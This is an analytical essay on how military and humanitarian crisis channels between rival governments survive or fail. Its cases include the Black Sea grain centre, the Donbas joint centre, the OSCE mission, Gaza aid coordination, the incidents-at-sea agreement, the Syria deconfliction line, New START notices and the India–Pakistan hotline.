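In March 2023 Russia offered to extend the Black Sea grain deal by only 60 days. Firstpost's *Russia agrees to extend Black Sea grain deal by 60 days* reported that its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said Moscow's later position would depend on progress for its own agricultural exports, and listed bank payments, transport, insurance, frozen assets and the ammonia pipeline. Ukraine's infrastructure minister, Oleksandr Kubrakov, replied that the agreement required at least 120 days. Türkiye and the UN confirmed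 an extension, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Turkey, UN confirm grain deal extension. Ukraine insists it's for 120 days* (2023) reported both lengths. Kubrakov had the better reading of the agreement's phrase "the same period", but this made little difference because Russia could insist on a shorter extension by threatening to end the agreement altogether. In May it agreed to two more months.

Halving the term raised the number of deadlines from three a year to six. Each deadline gave Moscow another chance to demand concessions, and shipowners had half as long to plan voyages before the guarantees might lapse.

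On 17 July Russia objected to another extension, and the agreement ended the next day, as its text allowed. The Russian *Foreign Ministry statement on the Istanbul agreements* (2023) announced that Russia was withdrawing its guarantees of safe navigation and that the centre would disband. Three days later a ministry spokeswoman said that the centre had concluded its work, to the "extreme discontent" of some participants.

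The ministry's main reason was a second agreement, signed the same day as the first, in which the UN had promised to help Russian food and fertiliser reach world markets. Russia had five goals under it:

- reconnecting its agricultural bank, Rosselkhozbank, to the SWIFT payment network
- importing spare parts for farm machinery
- obtaining insurance and access to foreign ports
- unfreezing the accounts of its farm and fertiliser companies
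- reopening the ammonia pipeline from Togliatti to the Odesa region

It said that none had been met. The UN secretary-general had proposed reconnecting a subsidiary of the bank instead, but Moscow called that unworkable. It also accused Ukraine of attacking Russian targets under cover of the corridor and of blowing up the ammonia pipeline on 5 June. The UN said only that damage to the pipeline had been reported and that its condition was unknown.

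Most of these demands concerned Western sanctions, banks and insurers, over which Ukraine and Türkiye had no power. Russia was using its hold on the grain centre to press governments that were not members. *Russia's game with the West* (2023), an analysis by the Polish think tank OSW, notes that the Kremlin made its return to the agreement conditional on the West meeting its demands.

Moscow also complained that the grain was going to the wrong countries. By its count, 26.3 million of the 32.8 million tonnes, about 80 percent, went to richer countries and less than 3 percent to the poorest. The UN's figures partly support this, since wealthier countries took a larger share than in 2017–2021, while the share of low-income countries stayed the same. But the agreement did not specify destinations. The World Food Programme shipped 725,000 tonnes of wheat through the corridor to countries such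 as Afghanistan and Yemen, and it bought 80 percent of its wheat from Ukraine that year.

### The joint control centre in eastern Ukraine

Russia had left a joint centre in Ukraine once before. After the first Minsk ceasefire of September 2014, Russian and Ukrainian officers set up the Joint Centre for Control and Co-ordination to stop shelling between government forces and the Russian-backed separatists of Donetsk and Luhansk. It was based in a sanatorium in Soledar, on the government's side of the line.

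Ukrainian and Russian officers sat in a room with telephones around the clock. When one side reported shelling, the other called the place it seemed to be coming from. According to Hromadske's *This is What Russia Withdrawing from Ukraine Ceasefire Coordination Means*, a ceasefire sometimes took dozens of calls, or a call from a general. General Borys Kremenetsky, who led the Ukrainian side, said in 2016 that the two sides could stop 70 percent of the shelling this way. He was assessing his own centre, but British officials also credited it with numerous local ceasefires. Many Ukrainians suspected that the Russian generals commanded the separatists, which would help explain why the generals' calls worked.

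All 75 Russian officers left the Joint Centre for Control and Coordination (JCCC) in Donbas on 19 December 2017. The Russian foreign ministry cited a "tense moral and psychological situation", restricted access to the front line, and a Ukrainian rule, due on 1 January, that would require Russian visitors to submit personal data in advance (UNIAN (2017), *Russia terminates work at JCCC in Donbas*). Russia's envoy to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body of 57 states, added that Kyiv had left four diplomatic notes unanswered since September (Lukashevich (2017), in *On the situation in Ukraine*).

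Yuri Ostakh, the Ukrainian commander at the centre, denied mistreatment and said both sides lived in the same conditions. Kremenetsky did confirm that the building had rules about which staircases the Russians could use, which he said were meant to avoid conflicts. Armed Ukrainians also escorted the unarmed Russians, and the two groups ate at different times. When a joint centre is on one side's territory, the host controls entry and daily life, but the guests can leave, so either side could have closed this one.

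Ukrainian diplomats thought that Russia wanted to force Kyiv to deal directly with the separatists, and a report from OSCE monitors fits that view. On 18 December the monitors called the centre's duty phones in three separatist-held towns. They reported that members of a separatist "ministry of emergency situations" answered two of the phones and a man from a separatist "contact group" answered the third. Nobody in separatist territory could guarantee the safety of Ukraine's officers there, so Ukraine then withdrew them, and the Russian officers did not return.

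The withdrawal may not have caused the worse shelling that Hromadske describes as one of its early consequences. The head of the OSCE monitors had said that fighting from 11 to 17 December was as intense as in February, the worst period of that year, but that week ended before the Russians left. The escalation may have been a cause of the departure or unrelated to it. The withdrawal more clearly reduced the information available about safe roads. OSCE patrols used to ask the centre which roads were safe on both sides of the line, and after December they could do so only on the government's side.

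### The OSCE monitoring mission

The OSCE monitors belonged to a separate civilian mission, which began in March 2014 at Ukraine's request. By 2022 it had 1,291 staff and was the OSCE's largest mission. In 2021 its teams made nearly 18,000 patrols and arranged close to 400 "windows of silence", short local truces in which crews repaired water, gas and power lines, according to the OSCE's *Chairman-in-Office and Secretary General expressed regret that no consensus reached* (2022).

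The mission needed permission both in the field and in Vienna. The monitors recorded that separatist fighters often kept them from the stretch of border with Russia that Kyiv did not control. Ukrainian units sometimes refused them access too. On one day in December 2017, the separatists and a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard each kept the monitors out of a military compound. In Vienna, all 57 member states had to agree to extend the mandate past 31 March 2022, and Russia refused.

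OSCE's *1365th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022) records Russia's reasons. Russia accused the mission of promoting Western accounts of the conflict, refusing to deal with the separatist authorities unless they accepted Kyiv's rule, and letting a Ukrainian unit take the mission's armoured vehicles. It also objected to the cost of a mission that was no longer working, since the OSCE had evacuated the staff when Russia invaded.

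Germany replied that Russia and the separatists had obstructed the monitors for years, and that Russia could end the emergency by ending its attack. France argued that Russia did not want witnesses to its invasion. The French explanation is more convincing, because Russia had agreed to earlier renewals despite the mission's alleged bias. The cost objection had some merit, but Canada and others proposed keeping only an administrative core so that the mission could return quickly. Russia rejected that too, and on 28 April the OSCE announced that it would close the mission.

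### Asking permission to move in Gaza

In Gaza, Israel does every job that the Istanbul centre divided among four parties. Aid organisations must clear their convoys with the Israeli authorities before going to a border crossing or near areas where Israeli troops are deployed. Israel receives and decides on these requests, and commands the soldiers and drones along the route. The main Israeli office involved is COGAT, a defence ministry body that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories.

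The UN records whether Israel lets each mission go ahead, denies it, or impedes it by obstructing it on the way. The organisation running the mission may also cancel it. The figures below combine UN agencies' counts for north Gaza, reported by Dawn, with figures from ActionAid's *Humanitarian Access Snapshot 13* and *Humanitarian Situation Update 342* from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office.

| Period | Area | Requests | Denied | Impeded | Went ahead |
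|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early October to 25 November 2024 | Besieged north | 91 | 82 | 9 | 0 |
| 15 October to 25 November 2025 | All Gaza | 335 | 29 | 82 | At most 224 |
| 12 to 18 November 2025 | All Gaza | 51 | 4 | 15 | 27 |

The first row comes from a siege and the others from a ceasefire, so we can infer little about the approval system from the improvement. The type of failure also changed. In 2024 Israel refused nine missions in ten outright, while in autumn 2025 it refused about 9 percent and impeded 24 percent. An organisation whose mission is impeded has already committed its trucks and staff. Dawn quotes the UN as saying that Israel initially approved four missions in November 2024, but they were so obstructed on the ground that they could not deliver anything.

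Averages also hide days when access was much worse. On 22 November 2025, Israel denied every UN mission to collect cargo from the Kerem Shalom crossing, according to OCHA's *Gaza Humanitarian Response* (2025). Three days later, only one of eight coordinated missions went ahead, the UN (2025) reported.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

An approved movement can still be attacked. On the night of 1 April 2024 an Israeli drone fired on three World Central Kitchen vehicles as they drove away from a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, on a journey the American food charity had coordinated with the Israeli military. The drone hit the vehicles one after another and killed seven aid workers.

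The military published the findings of its own inquiry four days later. Drone operators had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks and concluded that Hamas fighters were travelling in the cars that left afterwards. The people who decided to fire had not received the details of the approved plan, including that the workers would leave by car. The drone's camera could not pick out the charity's logo on the car roofs in the dark. The inquiry found that the strikes broke the military's rules, and the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded others.

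Australia, which had lost a citizen, appointed its former defence chief, Mark Binskin, to examine the case. He concluded in August 2024 that the Israeli military had not knowingly attacked the charity. The military's controls had failed, and confirmation bias probably made the misidentification worse. He also noted that armed local guards had travelled with the aid trucks, which may have made the convoy look like a Hamas convoy. World Central Kitchen called for an independent inquiry because the Israeli military was investigating itself.

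Both findings place the failure after the liaison office had approved the charity's plan. The crew watching the cars did not know about the plan, and the aid workers could speak to liaison officers but not to the unit with the drone. In Syria, by contrast, the American and Russian officers on the phone belonged to the commands whose aircraft they were trying to keep apart. A notification protects a convoy only if it reaches every unit that can fire on the route and those units must check it before firing.

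### The US-led centre after the ceasefire

On 17 October 2025, a week after a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas took effect, the US military opened a Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel. About 200 American personnel were to help monitor the ceasefire and get aid into Gaza, alongside Israeli officers and staff from other countries. The 335 requests in the table above date from the centre's first weeks, and a third of them failed. American officers could now talk to Israeli officers in the same building about a blocked convoy, but Israel still decided what crossed the border.

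That had not changed a year later. On 7 June 2026 Israel closed every crossing into Gaza, citing Iranian missile fire (Eichner 2026, *Israel halts humanitarian aid to Gaza until further notice*). COGAT said earlier food deliveries should prevent any humanitarian effect. In October Israel was reportedly delaying construction of a base for 150 foreign troops, part of an international force under the Board of Peace, the body led by President Trump that oversees the ceasefire. An American company had won the contract two months earlier, but its trucks could not enter Gaza, according to The Times of Israel (*Israel said blocking US firm from breaking ground on Gaza base*).

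In November, after floods swept away tens of thousands of tents, the Board of Peace called on Israel to let in winter supplies and described its measures so far as "insufficient" (Khaleej Times' *Trump's Board of Peace urges Israel to act immediately* (2026)). American involvement had not given Washington control of the crossings, or the board would not have needed to appeal in public.

Israel gives a different account of the shortages. COGAT said that more than 8,200 trucks of winter supplies and 91,000 tents had entered Gaza under a plan it ran with the board, the Red Cross and UNICEF, according to JNS's *Board of Peace urges Israel to 'immediately' facilitate winter supplies for Gaza* (2026). COGAT also said that Hamas could use some shelter components to rebuild its military infrastructure, and that COGAT was working with aid organisations on alternatives, according to The Times of Israel's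 *COGAT denies blame for blocking equipment from entering Gaza, points at Hamas*. The board also blamed Hamas for failing to disarm.

The UN says that it and its partners could do much more if Israel lifted its restrictions on relief items and aid groups. Israel's account and the UN's can both be accurate, because Israel counts trucks that enter and the UN counts missions that succeed. A truck may cross the border and unload, but the mission to collect its cargo may then fail.

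The two sides sometimes disagree about who stopped a shipment. In October 2026 COGAT said that Gaza's merchants had suspended commercial deliveries because Hamas was demanding about $3,200 per truck. The head of the private truckers' union said Israel had imposed the halt, but acknowledged that the Hamas-run economy ministry had been asking for the money, which the ministry called a donation. The dispute concerned half of all trucks entering Gaza.

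### Rules that would make closure harder

Automatic renewal helps protect a channel from neglect, and from a government that would like it to lapse without taking the blame, but not from a government willing to object openly. The grain agreement continued unless a party objected, while the OSCE mission ended unless every member agreed to extend it. A single Russian objection was enough to end either. A stronger rule would keep the mandate in force until all members agree to end it. The World Trade Organization similarly adopts dispute rulings unless every member, including the winner, votes against them. Under such a rule the OSCE mission could have kept its staff and budget, but the monitors would still have needed Russian permission to work behind Russian lines.

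Notice periods would have been more useful in Istanbul. South Korea gave Japan 90 days' notice, which left Seoul time to reverse its decision, whereas Russia gave one day. Ninety days' notice would not have forced the Russian navy to keep its guarantees, but breaking them before the notice ran out would have been an open violation instead of a lawful exit.

A required minimum number of inspectors would have prevented much of the deliberate delay. If the agreement had required five teams to work ten hours a day, each could have inspected two ships a day even at the slow pace of July 2023. The total of ten would have been about the rate of the previous autumn. The agreement would also have needed a fallback in case a member sent nobody. It could have made permanent the one that the UN and Türkiye improvised in October 2022, under which the other delegations inspect without the absent one. Russia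 would probably have resisted such a clause, since its inspectors were there to make sure that no weapons reached Ukraine.

A rule that treats silence as consent suits paperwork such as ship registration. If ships had been registered automatically unless someone objected within 48 hours, Russia would have had to reject the 29 waiting ships one by one and give reasons. It could have done so, but its refusals would have been on record.

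The same rule could get people killed in Gaza. A convoy that set out because COGAT had not replied would be driving toward troops who might never have heard of it. Where the silent party has weapons on the route, the request should go to a more senior officer after a missed deadline, and the convoy should wait for an explicit yes. Silence could still count as consent for lists of goods, such as tents and medicine, because a truck's safety at a crossing does not depend on an unseen drone crew.

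Publishing counts takes the fewest resources of these remedies and is the easiest to start without the controlling side's agreement. The UN's monthly figures did not stop the decline in Istanbul, but they help distinguish slow searches from searches that never happened. They would have put more pressure on Russia if the UN had named the delegation behind each refusal. The UN usually reported that the parties could not agree, probably to stay on working terms with all of them. In Gaza, the UN and COGAT could keep publishing separate figures but agree on one identification number for each shipment, so that anyone could follow it from the crossing to the warehouse and see where it stopped.

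## Routine use and what it does for survival

Inspectors in Istanbul cleared ships on most days for nearly a year, but Russia still ended the grain agreement with one day's notice. This is some evidence against the common belief that a crisis channel in daily use will outlast one that governments save for emergencies. Four longer-lived channels allow a fuller test: the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, the American–Russian line over Syria, the nuclear risk reduction centres, and the hotline between the military operations chiefs of India and Pakistan. Each carried ordinary traffic through at least one serious rupture between the two governments.

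### How ordinary traffic could protect a channel

A government that closes an emergency line on a quiet day loses nothing that day. But if its pilots use the line every few hours, closing it forces the government to cancel flights, keep its aircraft farther apart or accept more risk. These losses grow for as long as the line stays closed, while the closure has most of its effect as a protest on the day it is announced.

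In the illustrative crisis, closing the general hotline leaves a side 15 units ahead. Suppose the line also does ordinary work worth 1 unit a day to that side. After a week of closure it is still 8 ahead, but after three weeks it is 6 behind. If routine work protects channels in this way, we would expect busy lines still to be suspended, but only briefly, and some suspensions to be announced publicly but mostly not carried out.

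Regular traffic also trains the people on duty. Officers who speak every week know the procedure, and answering the phone is an ordinary part of their job, so they are less likely to need permission before answering. Regular tests, such as the hourly messages on the Washington–Moscow hotline, reveal faults early.

Test calls can reveal faults and keep interpreters in practice, but a government that closes a line used only for tests loses only those tests. Closing a line does more harm to the side that closes it when that side needs the messages the line carries.

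### The navies' agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, and their aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the two sides needed only two sessions of nine days each, and the naval staffs that ran them kept the subject "out of the political limelight". John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

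The agreement on incidents at sea is mostly a code of conduct for captains and pilots. Its main rules, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, require ships to take steps to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance during surveillance. Nobody may simulate an attack on the other side's ships. Crews manoeuvring near each other use accepted international signals, so a captain can tell a Soviet or American counterpart what the ship is about to do without asking anyone ashore. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that the agreement sets out general conduct instead of minimum distances, and that the two governments extended it to non-military ships in 1973.

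Each navy can raise a complaint through the other's naval attaché, and delegations meet once a year to review the past year's encounters. The agreement renews automatically every three years, and a government must give six months' notice to leave.

The annual review was nearly postponed in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. An American landing ship, the *Harlan County*, was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy counted eight Soviet violations against it in April. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the head of the navy considered postponing the review, which was due in Moscow on 12 May. Another admiral asked the Pentagon's civilian leadership to approve a 90-day delay in case the head of the navy wanted one. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponement because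 it might let the Soviets claim that Washington had breached the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate it. The violations were also a reason to attend, since the review was the place to seek redress for them.

The Americans went, but they declined the lavish entertainment of earlier years. The Soviet officers were miffed, and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Meetings continued in this plainer style under President Reagan, and in 1983 his navy secretary, John Lehman, said the agreement had "worked very well". He reported that patterns of Soviet harassment had stopped after the Americans raised them at the annual meeting, and that the US Navy had changed the way its fighters approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. Lehman was judging his own service's agreement, but his account is more credible because he admitted that the Americans also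 had habits to change.

The agreement's rules apply only outside territorial waters. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships off Crimea in waters that Moscow claimed as territorial, so the agreement did not settle who was at fault.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Washington suspended military contacts with Moscow, and the two navies skipped their yearly review of dangerous encounters. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* reports that they met again in Naples in June 2015, for the first time since November 2013. Between those meetings, a think tank counted almost 40 dangerous incidents between Russian and Western forces, so the navies missed the review in a year when it was badly needed. The same happened between China and the United States when China stayed away from their maritime meetings for 20 months.

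Reviews then became regular again. The *US Navy Statement on INCSEA*, from the US military's European Command (EUCOM), records one in Moscow in June 2016, and the US Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) adds meetings in July 2017 and July 2018. The delegations met in Washington in 2019, but the pandemic prevented a meeting in 2020. They met in Moscow on 25 May 2021, according to the US Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), and that appears to be the last review either navy announced.

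Neither government is known to have given notice of leaving since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Winkler thought the war could justify withdrawal, but argued that the negotiators had designed the agreement for just such a time. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American drone over the Black Sea, and the two defence chiefs talked by phone the next day. An annual review would have been a natural place to discuss the incident further. The code remains formally in force, and ships' crews may still follow it, but the annual meeting that enforced it seems not to have been held for five years.

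### What went on behind the Syrian suspensions

On 7 April 2017 American ships fired 59 cruise missiles at Syria's Shayrat air base after a chemical attack on a Syrian town. Russian personnel were at the base, and the Americans warned them beforehand over the deconfliction line. Russia's defence ministry announced that it would stop using the line from midnight, according to Lenta.ru's chronology of contacts between the two militaries. A Pentagon spokeswoman, Michelle Baldanza, confirmed the suspension but said that contacts over Syria were continuing and benefited everyone operating there.

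Moscow made a similar announcement that June, the day after an American jet shot down a Syrian warplane. It also said it would track coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates as targets. The same day, General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the American air headquarters in Qatar was still in touch with the Russians in Syria.

These events are what we would expect if closing the line also hurt the side that closed it. Moscow twice used the line for public protest, and its pilots lost little of the protection it gave them. The evidence that contact continued comes mainly from American officials, who had a reason to sound calm. But aircraft from both countries kept flying over the same parts of Syria without colliding, which would have been harder without any contact.

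The line worked least well in February 2018, when the two armies' ground forces came closest to a battle. On the night of 7 February, near the town of Khasham, several hundred fighters advanced on a Syrian Democratic Forces headquarters where a few dozen American troops were stationed. American officers had seen the force gathering and were in contact with the Russians before, during and after the attack. According to later Senate testimony by James Mattis, the US defence secretary, the Russian command in Syria said the attackers were not its people. American aircraft and artillery then fired on them for several hours.

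Many of the dead worked for Wagner, a Russian private military company with close ties to the Kremlin. The Russian officers on the phone may have had no control over the company, or may not have wanted to admit to any. The line performed perfectly that night as measured by calls answered and time to reply.

A call between two militaries can protect only the forces that each side acknowledges. Russia's disclaimer may have made the American attack easier to order, because Washington could infer from it that the strikes would not hit the Russian army. It also gave Moscow a way to avoid responding afterward. The call may well have limited the danger of a wider war, but it did not protect the men on the road to Khasham.

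### Which nuclear notices stopped

The nuclear risk reduction centres were also in daily use. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, they had exchanged 25,449 notifications by 1 February 2023, an average of nearly six a day over 12 years. Each reported a change such as the movement of a missile, the arrival of a bomber at a base or the destruction of a launcher.

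Routine use did not protect the New START notifications. Russia was still sending official messages about the treaty on 27 February 2023, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 27 No. 09*. The next day it notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and from that day it sent none of the notifications or data the treaty required, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025). In March the United States proposed an emergency session of the treaty's joint commission, and Russia promptly rejected the proposal. The United States stopped sending its own notifications on 1 June.

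Notifications of this type mainly benefit the government that receives them. The State Department called Russia's notices a principal means of learning which weapons Russia had converted or destroyed. Russia could stop sending them and still receive the American ones unless Washington retaliated. Six messages a day therefore put little pressure on Moscow, which lost the American notices only when Washington retaliated three months later.

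US officials also became less certain that Russia was within the treaty limits. They concluded that it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly at times. *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026) reports that they found Russia had "likely exceeded" the limits at the end of 2025. In both years they were highly confident that Russia had done nothing large-scale, because satellites can detect large-scale activity without notifications.

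Some notices continued. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea, and a 1989 agreement covers major exercises of strategic forces. In late March 2023, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, caused some confusion before confirming that Russia would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement, according to an AP report carried by ClickOrlando (2023). The United States kept sending both kinds of notice, according to Inside Defense's *Key Issues Budget 'parity' Summer CUAS demo EW in Ukraine*.

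Launch notices differ from the others because they protect the sender, which would suffer too if its rival misread a test. They also rest on separate agreements, so Russia's suspension of New START did not affect them. Moscow could still have stopped them with a second decision, and its own interest is a more convincing explanation than the legal separation for why it did not.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year and that Washington did not formally reply. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) declared that neither side had any obligations left under the treaty. The expiration also removed the legal basis for the thousands of notifications that Russia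 had suspended in 2023.

Launch notices continued after the treaty ended. Russia tested its Sarmat heavy missile on 12 May 2026, and when a reporter asked whether Moscow had notified other countries, presidential spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied "Of course", according to Vedomosti. In August the United States and 40 other states called on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of missile and space launches. Russia's foreign ministry objected to the appeal but said Russia already exchanged such notices with the United States, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, an independent account, also describes the 1988 arrangement as working. When a Russian submarine launched a missile from the Sea of Okhotsk on 28 October, American surveillance aircraft were there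 to watch. Russia had probably notified Washington, although public airspace warnings from 25 October could also have alerted the crews.

### Weekly calls between India and Pakistan

The armies of India and Pakistan each have a director general of military operations, and a hotline has connected the two offices since the 1971 war. After a crisis in 1990, the governments agreed to use it every week, even if only to pass routine information. Staff officers usually make the weekly call, on Tuesdays, and the directors general speak when there is something to settle.

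Regular contact has produced results in calmer periods. In February 2021 the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations agreed over the hotline to observe the ceasefire along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India had counted more than 5,000 violations in 2020, and only a handful followed the agreement. Both governments had their own reasons for wanting quiet, but the officers could agree on terms quickly because the hotline was already in place.

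On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile, apparently unarmed, that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan and killed nobody. Hotlines exist to explain this kind of accident, but India did not acknowledge the launch until two days later, and Pakistan complained that nobody had used the hotline. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance, then dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry.

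The line between the two armies was working that week. One possible obstacle to using it is that the missile belonged to the air force while the hotline belongs to the army, so the officers who knew about the launch were not the ones who spoke to Pakistan. India may also have wanted to understand what had happened before admitting to it. The army's staff had learned how to talk to Pakistan through scheduled calls every Tuesday, but those calls did not require the air force to tell the army anything. The two countries have also agreed to give notice of ballistic missile tests, but that agreement does not cover cruise missiles or accidents.

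The hotline stayed in use through a harder test in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, suspended a treaty on sharing river water, closed the main land crossing and expelled Pakistani military advisers. Pakistan responded with measures of its own. The armies still held their Tuesday call on 29 April, and India used it to protest about firing across the line.

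India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. Its director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said he had tried to explain the strikes to his counterpart, who rebuffed him and told him to expect a severe response. Three days of fighting with missiles, drones and artillery followed. At 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May the Pakistani director general, Major General Kashif Abdullah, called Ghai, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. They spoke again on 12 May.

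The hotline was only partly responsible for the ceasefire. American officials had been pressing both governments, and President Trump announced the ceasefire before either of them did. India insists that the two officers settled it without a mediator. Whichever account is right, political leaders decided to stop, and the officers used the hotline to set a time for troops on both sides to follow. That would have been harder to do in 85 minutes if the officers had never spoken and the line had gone unused for years.

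### A line that almost nobody used

On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries set up a deconfliction line between the US European Command and Russia's National Defense Management Center in Moscow. By late November the Americans had used it only once, apart from tests, to raise concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A Russian speaker in Wiesbaden, Germany, tested it twice a day. If the tests began when the line opened, there had been about 540 by late November.

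Nobody used the line when a stray missile killed two people in Poland that November, although the Pentagon had created it to prevent clashes involving NATO territory. NATO concluded that a Ukrainian air defence missile had probably caused the blast, so the Americans may have had little to ask the Russians. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* found no public sign that anyone had used the Washington–Moscow hotline over the war either.

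American and Russian pilots flew in the same airspace over Syria, so each side needed to know where the other was flying. American forces stayed out of the fighting in Ukraine, so the two militaries had little to coordinate each day. Alexander Vershbow, a former US ambassador to Moscow, told Reuters that a direct line between operational staffs can clarify intentions in a fast-moving situation "where maybe Washington is asleep".

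The Ukraine line lasted although it was hardly used. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the two militaries kept an emergency deconfliction line, presumably this one, after they had stopped high-level talks. Russia would have lost very little by closing it, but would also have gained very little, because hardly anyone would have noticed. A senior American official had said at the start that it was not an "all-purpose complaint line", and that narrow purpose may have protected it better than frequent use could.

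Conversations between senior officers were much less durable. In March 2022 Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley tried repeatedly to reach their Russian counterparts and failed, and later calls were rare. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, American, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators finished two days of talks in Abu Dhabi, and the US military then announced that it was restoring regular high-level contact with Russia. According to Lenta.ru, that contact had broken off in autumn 2021, before the invasion. General Alexus Grynkewich, who leads both the European Command and NATO's forces in Europe, was to speak for the American side.

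Political negotiations reopened this channel, and military routine had little to do with it. Contacts have continued since. In November 2026 Grynkewich said that the three-way military talks had made significant progress and that he expected more from another meeting in Abu Dhabi, according to Argumenty i Fakty. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said in October that Russia also has an emergency channel to NATO that it uses "when necessary", Kommersant reported.

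### Does the traffic keep the line open?

Looking only at channels that lasted would make any feature they share seem to help survival, so the table also includes some that did not last. The column on who loses is a judgement based on the public record.

| Channel | Ordinary traffic | Who loses if it stops | What happened under strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria air line | 10 to 12 calls a day in late 2017 | Both air forces | Contact continued behind two announced suspensions |
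| Incidents-at-sea agreement | Signals between ships, one review a year | Both navies | Agreement in force, reviews interrupted in 2014 and apparently after 2021 |
| India–Pakistan hotline | One call a week | Both armies | In use before, during and after the fighting of 2025 |
| Launch notices | One before each test launch | Both, including the sender | Continued after New START ended |
| New START notifications | Nearly six a day | Mainly the recipient | Russia stopped them in a day |
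| Istanbul grain centre | Up to 11 inspections a day | Mainly Ukraine and grain buyers | Russia slowed it, then ended it |
| Main Korean liaison line | Two calls a day | Neither side loses much | Silent for nearly half of 18 years |
| Ukraine line | Two tests a day | Hardly anyone on a quiet day | Apparently stayed open |

Whether the side tempted to close a channel needs its messages is a better predictor of survival than how often the channel is used. Pilots over Syria need the messages, and so does a government about to test a missile. North Korea, by contrast, lost little more than a morning and an evening greeting when it stopped answering. New START notifications passed nearly six times a day and stopped overnight, while the India–Pakistan hotline, with one scheduled call a week, stayed in use through the fighting of 2025.

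The Istanbul centre also shows that heavy traffic can make closure more attractive. Every shipload of grain made the centre more valuable to Ukraine, and so gave Russia more to bargain with. If routine work benefits one side much more than the other, it raises the other side's gain from closing, s, by more than it raises what that side would lose.

Even among the channels that lasted, shared danger may explain both the frequent use and the survival. Two air forces that operate in the same small airspace will call each other often and will also want to keep the line. The order of events in South Asia supports this reading, since India and Pakistan agreed on weekly calls after a crisis had frightened them. A government that no longer wants a channel usually stops sending routine messages and answering urgent ones at about the same time.

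An interruption unrelated to the dispute would help show whether habit or need keeps a channel in use. The pandemic came close to providing one. It cancelled the navies' review in 2020 and led Washington and Moscow to pause nuclear inspections that March. The navies met again in 2021, but inspections had still not resumed when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Russia refused them from that year on. The navies' habit of meeting survived the interruption, while the pause may have helped end the inspections. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because inspections also required admitting foreign officers to missile bases, a much larger concession than a day of talks between admirals.

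Routine work has a clearer effect on readiness than on survival. It keeps a tested link and a practised officer at each end, and it provides a scheduled call that neither government has to request during a crisis. The 85 minutes in May 2025 suggest that readiness is worth having even if it does nothing to prevent closure. Two test calls a day take only a few minutes of an interpreter's time.

Governments designing a channel could use it for routine business that the side more likely to close it needs. For two navies, that might be storm warnings, the positions of disabled ships or requests for help with search and rescue. Closing the channel in protest would then deprive that government's own sailors of something they use. The work would also have to remain useful when relations are bad, and the other side should not depend on it much more heavily than the likely closer does, or the channel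 would become another thing to bargain with.

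## Backup channels and third-party hosts

A government can be reluctant to close a line that carries traffic it needs, but some governments close lines anyway. Extra lines, a common precaution, guard against broken cables but not against a government that has decided not to talk. A third-party host, meaning a state or organisation outside the dispute that carries messages or runs part of a channel, can sometimes still reach that government.

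### What another line adds

Suppose two hypothetical lines each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently. Both are then down 1 percent of the time, so at least one works 99 percent of the time.

If there is also a 30 percent chance that one decision stops every line (a common-cause failure), the chance of getting a message through falls from 99 percent to 69 percent (0.7 × 0.99). A third line raises it by less than one point, and even perfect equipment could not raise it above 70 percent.

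| Arrangement | No political closure | 30% chance of a political closure |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 90% | 63% |
| Two lines | 99% | 69.3% |
| Three lines | 99.9% | 69.9% |
| Two lines and a host | 99% or more | 84% |

The host in the last row gets through half the time during a closure, which adds 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 points. Even a host that got through in only one closure out of 40 would add about three-quarters of a point and still be a better choice than a third line.

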